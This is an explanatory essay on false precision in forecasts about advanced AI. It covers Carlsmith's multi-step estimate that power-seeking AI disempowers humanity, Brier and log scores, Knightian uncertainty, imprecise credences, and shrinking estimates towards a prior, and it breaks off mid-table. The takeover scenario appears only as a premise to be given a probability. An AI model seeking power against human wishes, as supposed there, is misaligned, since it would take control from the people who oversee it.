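# False precision in probability estimates and growth models of advanced AI

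## Risk, uncertainty and what makes a number falsely precise

False precision means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence supports. Critics see it in three kinds of estimate about advanced AI: the probability that it ends in catastrophe, the date by which it will change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did, and the rate at which output would then grow. Philanthropic funders and policymakers use these estimates to decide how much AI risk matters and what work to fund. The critics say that nobody knows enough to make them, and that funders end up favouring whatever is easy to count, such as computing power, over work on institutions and politics. Defenders answer that people can score, compare and correct an explicit number, but not a phrase like "a serious risk".

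Take a funder who hears that AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, heard roughly this from one of its own researchers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems seeking power against human wishes will permanently disempower humanity. He broke the story into six steps and put a probability on each, supposing the earlier ones true:

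- it becomes feasible to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build it (80%);
- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%);
- some systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%);
- this grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone (40%);
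- that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Then he multiplied 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 to get about 0.05. In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10%.

Such a number is a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and so are the six figures that went into it. It can't be a frequency, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built these systems and how many of them met with catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for estimating "p(doom)", the field's term for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledged that he held his own estimate loosely. When he used low and high values for the six steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about that day. So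 even as a report of his own opinion, the original 5% was accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Given those warnings, the figure doesn't seem falsely precise, because he claimed about as much as his evidence supported. Problems start when a figure is quoted without its warnings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, supports its claim of a broad consensus with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20%, a range of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Listed together, these look like estimates of the same probability, but Bengio was speaking of AI turning out "catastrophic", Amodei of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and the survey question was conditional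 on AI already outperforming people at every task.

### Precision, accuracy, calibration and resilience

An estimate can be good in several different ways. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten in some town. Anna has the climate records and puts the chance of rain at 30% every morning. Ben says 31.7% every morning. Carla has satellite pictures, and she says 90% on each of the three days that turn out wet and 10% on the other seven.

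Precision is how finely someone states a number, and Ben's forecasts are the most precise. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened, and Carla's are by far the closest. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Anna's is perfect, while Carla's is slightly off, because it rained on all of her 90% days and on none of her 10% days. Suppose Dev, who has never heard of the town, also guesses 30%. An hour with the records wouldn't change Anna's estimate, but it might move Dev's to 10% or 60%. Their estimates differ in resilience, which is how little an estimate would be expected to move with more evidence or thought. The figure "30%" doesn't show how resilient the estimate is, so the forecaster has to state that separately.

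The usual measure of accuracy goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) by Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score in its common form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Anna is off by 0.7 on three days and by 0.3 on seven, which gives (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Carla is off by 0.1 every day and scores 0.01. Ben's extra digits make his score slightly worse than Anna's, at 0.2103. Dev's forecasts were made in ignorance but score exactly the same as Anna's.

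The online textbook chapter *Probabilistic Metrics and Proper Scoring Rules* describes a forecaster who always gives the base rate as "perfectly calibrated but useless". "Useless" is too strong, because the base rate Anna gives is the best number to use when planning a wedding a year ahead. But calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster, since anyone with the records can pass it by giving the base rate.

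The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores nearer zero are better. If an AI catastrophe happened, a forecaster who had put it at 10% would score ln 0.10 = −2.30, and one who had put it at 1% would score ln 0.01 = −4.61. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.81 and 0.98. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity on the logarithmic rule but only 1 on the Brier rule. If the catastrophe didn't happen, the first two forecasters would score −0.11 and −0.01, so that single outcome would do very little to show which of them was right. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would survive it to calculate the scores.

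Both rules are what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating exactly what she believes and worse by stating anything else. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If she believes p and says q, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

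A forecaster cannot reduce the p(1 − p) term in her expected penalty, and the other term is zero only when her stated probability q equals her belief p. Someone who believes 10% but says 30% to get attention adds 0.04 to her expected penalty. Forecasting tournaments depend on this property. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. But forecasts can be scored only against known outcomes, preferably many of them.

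### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from. Some come from pure reasoning, which can show without any throws that a perfect die has one chance in six of landing on a six. Others come from statistics. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so he treats the loss as a cost like labour or materials. Insurance does the same for house fires. Knight called the rest estimates. His example is a manufacturer who is deciding whether to enlarge his works and forms an opinion as best he can. Too few decisions resemble his for anyone to tabulate how often such opinions prove right. Knight reserved "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable ones, which are now called Knightian uncertainty.

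Critics of AI forecasts often rely on this distinction, but Knight was less strict about putting numbers on unique events than a quick reading suggests. He observed that a businessman judges how likely his own estimate is to be correct, and that his action depends as much on this confidence as on the estimate. This is close to the modern idea of resilience. Knight also allowed that one could group a person's past judgments, instead of similar events, and learn something about how far to trust the next one. A forecasting tournament does much the same when it scores one person over many questions. Defenders of AI forecasts can fairly claim Knight's support up to this point, but he tied such a record to "a more or less defined field of prediction", and skill at forecasting next year's elections may not carry over to forecasts for 2070. He even granted that when a person faces a single isolated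 case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, though the economist Daniel Ellsberg's later puzzle about bets on an urn suggests that people do treat measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty differently.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book on the same subject, Keynes (1937) ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly so, and the weather is moderately so. The most uncertain were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. For these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Questions about how AI will affect the economy or human control over AI look much like the last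 few items on that list.

Keynes argued that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than it has proved in the past, and they assume that current prices and opinions correctly reflect what is coming. Because each person knows his own judgment is worthless, they also copy the average. Keynes called the result a conventional judgment, which is liable to change suddenly and violently because it has so little basis.

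Some of the agreement around 10% may be of this conventional kind. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. AI researchers disagreed far more when 1,321 of them took the question in a 2023 survey. Their median was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A funder who took the models' agreement as fresh evidence would probably be counting published human opinion twice.

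Knight's difficulty was with assigning probabilities to events. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI, applies to AI the more radical worry that nobody has yet thought of some of the relevant events. On the usual mathematical account, probabilities belong to a set of distinct outcomes that somebody can describe, so an incomplete list undermines the exercise. The problem seems worse for estimates that add up separate routes to catastrophe, because a route left off the list contributes nothing to the total. Dividing the future into "catastrophe" and "everything else" doesn't require knowing what is in either half. Carlsmith saw the problem with building a total from parts, and treated his product as a lower bound to which he would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

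### Between a coin toss and complete ignorance

Knight thought that both ends of his scale, pure risk and pure uncertainty, were idealizations, and nearly every case falls between them. No two buildings have exactly the same risk of fire, so even an insurer's statistics rest on a rough grouping, and no decision is completely unlike all others. One can always assemble a class of similar cases by loosening the standard for similarity, but the looser the standard, the less one can learn from the class.

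A single AI estimate can combine probabilities that differ greatly in how well the evidence supports them. A forecast of whether a given kind of system will be affordable by some date can rest partly on trends in cost and performance, which people have measured for years. There is no precedent for such a system taking control away from humanity, so estimates of that risk rely on looser comparisons. Carlsmith found some hope in the fact that societies had held back from nuclear power and human cloning. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and he worried that he had discussed the risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already shared his concern. Multiplying a well-supported 65% by a poorly supported 40% gives 26%, which is no better supported than the 40% but looks as precise as if both inputs were well supported.

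False precision is therefore a matter of degree. A forecaster whose evidence supports 2% or 30% as well as it supports 10% overstates what she knows if she lets "10%" pass for a measurement, but not if she also gives the range. *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some experts decline to be explicit about their uncertainty because doing so "conveys more precision than is warranted", which leaves listeners to supply their own numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among the best-known critics of AI catastrophe estimates, place these estimates close to the ignorance end of the scale.

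### Who uses the numbers, and two separate complaints

Funders both use and produce forecasts about advanced AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote as head of Open Philanthropy that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, within twenty years. Later, on his blog Cold Takes, he put the chance at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, drawing on technical reports, many of them produced by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also pays outsiders for such work. It recommended $26,675 to Rutgers University for a paper on how quickly AI capabilities might advance. Policy writers use probabilities of catastrophe as premises in arguing for treaties. Funders and governments can use growth models to judge how large the stakes would be if AI did much of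 the world's work. These models are sets of equations that project economic output over time from labour, capital, technology and research.

The critics make two independent claims about these numbers. The first is that the evidence does not support figures this exact, or perhaps any figures. The second is that the numbers distort funding through measurability bias, the habit of giving too much weight to factors or projects because they are easy to quantify.

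An unwarranted number can be harmless if the conclusion barely depends on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models whether states would keep an agreement to restrain AI, assuming a catastrophe probability of at least 10% if they don't. On its assumptions, a state would break the agreement only if it thought its odds of winning the race were about 3 to 1 or better. This result follows if keeping the agreement is worth 1 and winning is worth 1.5, since breaking it is then the better choice only when the chance of winning exceeds 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. Halving the catastrophe probability to 5% lowers the threshold only to 70%. The value a state puts on winning affects the threshold much more.

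Even if counts of the processing power used to train AI are sound, a funder might still back too many projects about processing power, because a proposal with a graph is easier to defend to a board than one about a regulator's independence.

Evidence about one claim is therefore poor evidence about the other. Bad forecasting records would bear on whether the figures are warranted, while the claim about funding depends on what funders would have done without them. Karnofsky said unusually directly that without his view of the timing, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but that the view was important to ranking it as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to. His statement shows that a belief about probability raised a cause's priority, but not quite that a number did, because he offered "at least 10%" as a gloss on "nontrivial likelihood" and had reached the view through a long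 series of undocumented conversations. He called 10% moderately robust and 1% highly robust. His statement also doesn't address the choice critics care about most, between countable and uncountable work within AI. Open Philanthropy does fund uncountable work of a political kind. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes its support for research on governance and for getting companies and governments to adopt good ideas. But the funder selects that work for its bearing on transformative AI, so a critic can still ask what happens to political questions that don't fit the forecast.

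## Whether deep uncertainty can be expressed as one probability

Suppose a funder can afford one of two grants. Grant A pays for a training programme that evaluators have measured several times, and it yields about 100 units of good. Grant B pays for a campaign for an international treaty on AI, which yields 10,000 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The funder puts the campaign's chance of success at 2%, which gives Grant B an expected value of 200 units, twice that of Grant A. But she has little more reason to choose 2% than 0.1% or 5%. Over that range, Grant B's expected value runs from 10 to 500 units, and it exceeds Grant A's only if the chance of success is above about 1%.

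Knight would have classed her 2% as an estimate, and Keynes might have denied that she could calculate any probability here. Precise Bayesians think she should still have a single credence, update it as evidence comes in, and choose the grant with the higher expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Their critics think she may sometimes decline to settle on one number.

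### The case for a single number

The usual argument starts with bets. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, each proposed to define a person's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. Take a ticket that pays $1 if the treaty campaign succeeds. If 2 cents is the price at which the funder would as soon sell the ticket as buy it, her credence is 2%. From there the argument runs roughly as follows, in the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*:

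1. Someone with credence q in a claim should find it acceptable either to buy or to sell a $1 ticket on that claim for q dollars.
2. If her credences break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can combine such tickets into a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which she loses money whatever happens.
3. Credences that leave her open to a certain loss are defective.
4. So her credences ought to obey the rules of probability.

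Step 2 is a theorem. If the funder gives the campaign a 2% chance of success and a 99% chance of failure, she will pay $1.01 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. If her two numbers are 2% and 90%, the bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 92 cents and collects $1. Conversely, with some restrictions on the bets, nobody can build a Dutch book against credences that obey the rules.

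Step 3 is easier to resist, because she can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The bookmaker might also take the wrong side of the same bets by mistake, which would give her a guaranteed gain. Some defenders therefore suppose that she must post odds and accept whatever bets her opponent picks. A funder with a budget is in roughly that position, since keeping the money is also a choice with consequences.

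Step 1 matters more for false precision because it introduces the single number. Suppose the funder would pay at most 0.1 cents for the ticket on success and would sell it for no less than 5 cents. For the opposite ticket, which pays $1 if the campaign fails, she would pay at most 95 cents and accept no less than 99.9 cents. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets takes in at most 95.1 cents and has to pay out $1. If he buys both from her, he pays at least $1.049 and gets $1 back. He can't build a Dutch book either way, even though no single number describes her prices. The threat of exploitation is a reason to keep her prices coherent, but not a reason to buy and sell at the same price. It also doesn't favour any particular number, since funders at 0.1% and 5% are equally safe from bookmakers, even though they would choose different grants.

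According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the work of Ramsey and de Finetti was one of two strands that led to a more general argument by the American statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage began with preferences among acts, where an act is anything that has a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. His axioms, which *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics* lists, require among other things that a rational person can compare any two acts and that her preferences never run in a circle. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, that outcome must not affect which act she prefers (the "sure-thing principle"). The event she would rather bet on must also stay the same when the prize changes. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the axioms chooses as if she gave every event exactly one probability and maximised expected utility, which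 is the average of how much she wants each outcome, weighted by its probability.

If Savage is right, picking Grant B shows that the funder puts p at 1% or more, and picking Grant A shows that she puts it at 1% or less. One could find her exact figure by changing the size of Grant A until she had no preference between the two. If that happened at 200 units, her p would be 2%.

The words "as if" leave a gap in this argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out, the probabilities that Savage derives need not be the person's actual beliefs, although they may be the best explanation of her choices. The argument also assumes that she can compare any two acts, which is close to the point in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between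 two options, which means judging them equally good, from being undecided. Raising Grant A from 100 units to 101 would settle the choice if the funder were indifferent, but not if she is undecided because p could be 0.1% or 5%.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that many people make in a way no single probability can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball.

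First, people choose between a prize if the ball is red and the same prize if it is black. Many choose red, since they know that 30 balls are red. Then they choose between the prize for "red or yellow" and the prize for "black or yellow". Many now choose "black or yellow", since they know that this covers 60 balls. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Choosing red over black means r > b. Choosing "black or yellow" means b + y > r + y, and hence b > r, so no probabilities can fit both choices.

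The two choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball loses either bet in the first choice and wins either bet in the second, so yellow should not affect whether someone prefers red or black.

Many experimental subjects choose this way, though some studies have found the pattern to be less common than people usually assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think that subjects apply a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't. Someone who suspects that the experimenter has rigged the mix of unknown balls in the urn can prefer to bet on the known ones and still hold precise probabilities.

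Even taken at face value, the urn shows how people choose, not how they ought to choose, so a defender of Savage can call the choices a mistake. It is harder for the defender to explain why the two kinds of knowledge should count the same in a decision. By symmetry, a precise Bayesian would probably give black a probability of one third, the same as red. She can add that her figure for black is less resilient, because a few draws from the urn would change it a lot but would hardly change her figure for red. But if she is betting once, with no chance to learn more, maximising expected value gives her no reason to prefer red.

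### Credences that cover a range

An imprecise credence represents a belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that the evidence allows. In Ellsberg's urn, every member puts the probability of red at one third, but their figures for black range from 0 to two thirds. In the funder's case, their figures for p range from 0.1% to 5%.

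The committee then needs a way to decide. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a cautious rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across all the probabilities in the set, is highest. With a $1 prize, a bet on red is worth 33 cents under every member's probabilities, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 67 cents, while "red or yellow" could be worth as little as 33 cents, since there may be no yellow balls. Someone following the rule therefore bets on red and on "black or yellow", the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem.

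The rule favours Grant A, because 100 units is more than the 10 that Grant B is worth at p = 0.1%. It is still less cautious than the maximin rule, which *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* discusses for regulators who can't assign probabilities and are tempted to eliminate the worst-case scenario. A funder using maximin would look only at outcomes and reject Grant B even if p were 90%, because it might yield nothing.

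Under a more permissive rule, called maximality, the funder rejects an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Grant B has the higher expected value when p is above 1% and Grant A when p is below 1%, so the funder may choose either.

### DiGiovanni's case against the best guess

Anthony DiGiovanni defends imprecise credences in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). He imagines someone asking whether working towards a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of existential catastrophe. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. But it could also come too early, when AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to carry over, and reckless developers might gain ground while careful ones complied. If forced to answer after long thought, she would say "lower",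 but the answer feels arbitrary to her. DiGiovanni thinks she may be right to suspend judgement, though he isn't confident that this question calls for it.

Suspending judgement, as DiGiovanni means it, goes further than having an estimate that lacks resilience. A funder with an unstable estimate of 2% still thinks Grant B is better and will switch when she learns more, whereas a funder who suspends judgement doesn't think either grant is better, and a little evidence won't change that. DiGiovanni's example is the open letter calling for a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures. If the number rose to 40,000, someone who had been exactly balanced between the two sides ought now to favour a pause, but someone who had suspended judgement could reasonably continue to do so.

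He also takes "degree of belief" to mean a person's judgement of how plausible something is, not the odds she would accept on it. She then uses that judgement to make decisions. On this definition, the betting argument alone can't establish which judgements of plausibility the evidence supports, because it rests on a theorem about the form of her choices.

**Arbitrary endpoints.** If a single estimate of 2% is arbitrary, so are the endpoints of a range from 0.1% to 5%, and the funder now has two made-up numbers to defend. DiGiovanni accepts that any exact boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since real beliefs are vague, but he argues that a range is less arbitrary than a single number. The grant example supports his argument under the permissive rule. Any range that starts below 1% and ends above it gives the same verdict, so it hardly matters whether the top is 5% or 7%. His argument is much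 weaker for worst-case choice, where the verdict depends only on the bottom of the range. A funder who moved the bottom from 0.9% to 1.1% would switch from Grant A to Grant B.

DiGiovanni argues that there is often no privileged way to turn a range into one probability by giving every value in it equal weight. The classic illustration is a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 centimetre. Equal weight on lengths gives a probability of one half that a cube's side is under half a centimetre, but equal weight on the area of a face gives one quarter. Similarly, if the funder spreads her weight evenly over percentages from 0.1% to 5%, the average is 2.55%, and Grant B is worth 255 units. If she instead expresses the probability as "one chance in N" and spreads her weight evenly over N from 20 to 1,000, the average is about 0.4%, and Grant B is worth 40. Describing the same range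 differently reverses the ranking of the grants.

She may have a hunch that some values are more likely than others, and a precise Bayesian will ask why she should ignore it. DiGiovanni answers that she can take the hunch into account without letting it fix a single number, because she may not know whether her hunches are reliable on unfamiliar questions. That seems fair for a weak hunch. But if she strongly doubts that p is anywhere near 0.1%, treating all parts of the range alike discards something she knows, and she should probably narrow the range.

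People who make precise forecasts about geopolitics do better than chance, and superforecasters, who have top records in scored tournaments, do much better. Gregory Lewis argues that similar thinking should therefore give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions to take, and he also wants forecasters to report how resilient their estimates are. DiGiovanni replies that declining to pick a number is different from picking one at random, so beating chance doesn't count against ranges. He adds that nobody has direct evidence of calibration about the far future, and that decisions about rare events can depend on the third decimal place. The grants are an example, because the funder has to tell 0.5% from 1.5%. Still, the forecasters' record is some reason to think that careful guesses contain information, and a funder who used the widest range she honestly could would risk losing it.

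One objection to the permissive rule is that it leads to paralysis, since a rule that allows both grants doesn't help anyone choose between them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen applies this objection to charities. Bed nets may increase population growth, which has so many good and bad knock-on effects that, under the permissive rule, one couldn't rank a charity that distributes bed nets above one that grants the wishes of sick children. DiGiovanni points out that imprecision doesn't paralyse people in everyday matters, since on any sensible probabilities it is safer to walk on the pavement than blindfolded in the road. Where the rule leaves several options open, he would let other considerations decide, such as a duty to address wrongs happening now.

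This reply is a problem for anyone worried about measurability bias. Suppose the funder can't rank the two grants by their consequences and breaks the tie by choosing the one she could more easily defend to her board. She will always choose the training programme. Her money would still go to whatever is easy to measure, even though her credences would reflect her uncertainty more honestly than a bare 2%.

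**Ignoring useful evidence.** Under the worst-case rule, good news may not change the decision. If a study raised the top of the funder's range from 5% to 50% and left the bottom at 0.1%, she would still choose Grant A. A range from 0 to 100% has a deeper problem, because someone who starts with it can never learn. No evidence can move the committee members at 0 and 100%, and the values between them still fill the gap. The funder's narrower range can move. Evidence five times as likely if the campaign will succeed as if it won't would shift her range to about 0.5% to 21%, and she would still be undecided. Evidence ten times as likely would raise the bottom to about 1%, and anything stronger would make Grant B the better choice across her whole range.

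Learning can widen a range of probabilities. The philosopher Roger White imagines a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether the claim is true writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and hides which side is which. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. If the coin lands with the claim showing, it has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads becomes the same as your credence in the claim, which is the whole range from 0 to 100%. The range widens in the same way if the denial is showing, so you knew before looking that this would happen. Defenders of ranges reply that people with different precise opinions about the claim would also disagree about the toss after seeing the coin, and that none of them would have reasoned badly. That may be right, but it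 still means that free information can make a decision harder.

**Bets in sequence.** Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argued that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. In a version of his example, a bettor who knows nothing about a coin's bias knows she will be offered two bets. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Together they earn $5 for certain, so refusing both looks irrational. Yet if the chance of heads could be anything, each bet alone could have an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, and she may refuse each in turn. Elga first held that no rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of rule does. Even the worst-case rule leads her to accept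 both if she plans ahead, because once she holds the first bet, taking the second turns a possible loss of $10 into a certain gain of $5.

These objections are stronger against particular decision rules than against the idea that the evidence can leave a range of probabilities open. But a funder can't act on a range without some rule, and none of the rules so far would satisfy everyone.

### Ngo on reporting beliefs about unprecedented events

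Some disputes over numbers come from different conventions for reporting a belief. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two. People who follow "inside view" norms report their beliefs directly, while those who follow "Knightian" norms first adjust for flaws and gaps in their picture of the world that they can't identify. After this adjustment, someone who can't imagine any future in which people cooperate with aliens might put the chance at 10% or 30% instead of near zero.

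Ngo makes the adjustment because he thinks the hardest part of predicting the distant future is often finding the right question. If someone had been asked two hundred years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023, she would have compared it with every science she could think of, which would not have included computer science.

Misunderstandings arise when two people follow different norms without noticing. For example, one says that her credence in an AI catastrophe is 90%. The other takes this as a claim to foresee an unprecedented event with 90% confidence, replies that nobody can do that, and never asks for her reasons. Ngo writes that this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. He advises speakers to describe their models ("I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive"), or to give a number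 and say that it omits the adjustment others would make. The funder could tell her colleagues that her model of treaty politics implies 2%, before any allowance for what she has missed.

This would help people understand each other, but it doesn't settle how large the adjustment should be or which way it should go. Ngo concedes that people, himself included, often add all the unexplained probability to whichever side they think doesn't carry the burden of proof, which he calls unprincipled. One commenter on his essay objected that doubts about a model make the outlook less bleak only if there is something reassuring to fall back on. More generally, anyone who discounts a shaky estimate needs another estimate to move towards. Suppose a pessimist's model implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, and she thinks the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Her overall credence is about 45% if she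 would otherwise put the chance at 1%, and 70% if she would otherwise put it at 50%.

### Shrinking weak estimates towards a prior

Long before he wrote about AI timing for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky made that starting point explicit in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He criticised donors who rank charities by rough calculations and ignore how rough they are.

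He illustrated the remedy with BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by their reviews. The site treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. Under that formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The formula gives a few high reviews little weight because they might be luck.

For grants, the average beer becomes a prior, meaning what the funder would expect of a grant like this before she sees the estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the adjusted value is

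(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²),

where m and s are the prior's mean and standard deviation, x is the estimate and e is its standard error. In words, it is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which the one with less spread counts for more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

Suppose the funder expects grants to yield about 50 units on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Her estimate for Grant A is 100 with a standard error of 10, so the estimate gets 25 times the weight of the prior, and the adjusted value is about 98. Her estimate for Grant B is 200 with a standard error of 200, so the prior gets 16 times the weight of the estimate, and the adjusted value is about 59. That amounts to cutting p from 2% to 0.59%. Grant A now ranks higher, although the original estimate for Grant B was twice as large.

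The funder uses a single probability throughout and has no special dislike of the unknown. She only allows for the fact that a surprisingly high estimate with a large error is probably too high. The problem gets worse when she picks the best of many such estimates. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses this effect, called the "optimizer's curse". If ten grants were each really worth 100 units, and she estimated each with a standard error of 200, the highest of her ten estimates would be about 400 on average.

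The ranking now depends on the prior. Suppose treaty campaigns vary far more in value than training programmes, so that the right standard deviation for Grant B is 500. Then its estimate gets about six times the weight of the prior, its adjusted value is about 179, and it ranks well ahead of the other grant. If both grants share the same prior mean and standard deviation, the ranking changes when the standard deviation reaches about 141. The funder has replaced uncertainty about p with uncertainty about how widely the value of such projects varies, and for political campaigns she may have little evidence about that either.

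In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, David Barry showed how much this can matter for real charities. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved, assumed it was at the edge of the best 5%, and calculated the prior, meaning what donors should have expected beforehand. The prior is about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

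The adjusted estimate also depends on the shape of the prior. Karnofsky applied his formula to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises or threatens something enormous with no evidence. With a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X whose error is also X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so once X exceeds 1, larger promises are worth less. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but objected that neither the normal distribution nor its usual alternative, the log-normal, fits cases like this. Under a normal prior, results hundreds of standard deviations from the mean are practically impossible. If a few projects achieve thousands of times more than the typical one, as people who fund work on AI catastrophe often believe of their own grants, a prior with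 more room for extremes would shrink their estimates much less.

If the funder reached 2% after considering how often treaty campaigns succeed, her figure already includes a prior, and shrinking it again would count the same pessimism twice. The formula is meant for raw estimates, such as one she gets by multiplying several guesses together.

Karnofsky thought that donors could rarely make the adjustment with a formula, because nobody can say which group of past projects should supply the prior. He preferred to state his intuition as an intuition and let others challenge it. GiveWell's later page, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, argues that people should hesitate more when the reasoning behind an action is shakier, even after they have adjusted the probability.

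Correctly accounting for noise can therefore be enough to favour well-measured projects. A funder who chooses the training programme over the treaty campaign may be biased towards what she can count, or she may be making a reasonable allowance for error. To tell which, one would have to know what prior she used and where it came from. If she took it from measured programmes and applied it to political campaigns without asking whether the campaigns vary more, the critics' complaint would be justified.

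She could also improve Grant B's estimate with further research. If this cut the standard error from 200 to 50 and the estimate stayed at 200, Grant B's adjusted value on the narrower prior would rise from 59 to 125, above Grant A's.

### Looking for options that hold up

Robust decision making starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for long-term policy problems where experts can't agree on the right model or the odds. Analysts test each option in many models or scenarios and look for the conditions under which it does badly. Then they change the options to remove the worst weaknesses and test them again. They want a plan that does acceptably in most scenarios, even if it isn't the best in any.

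A common way to compare options is by regret, the gap between what an option yields and what the best available choice would have yielded in the same scenario. The table shows the regret of the two original grants and two new options, measured against the better of the two grants. The first new option splits the money equally between the grants, assuming that half the money buys half the expected result. The second spends a tenth of the money on a pilot that reveals whether p is above 1%, then puts the rest into whichever grant is better.

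| Option | Value if p = 0.1% | Value if p = 2% | Value if p = 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Grant B | 10 | 200 | 500 | 90 |
| Half to each | 55 | 150 | 300 | 200 |
| Pilot first | 90 | 180 | 450 | 50 |

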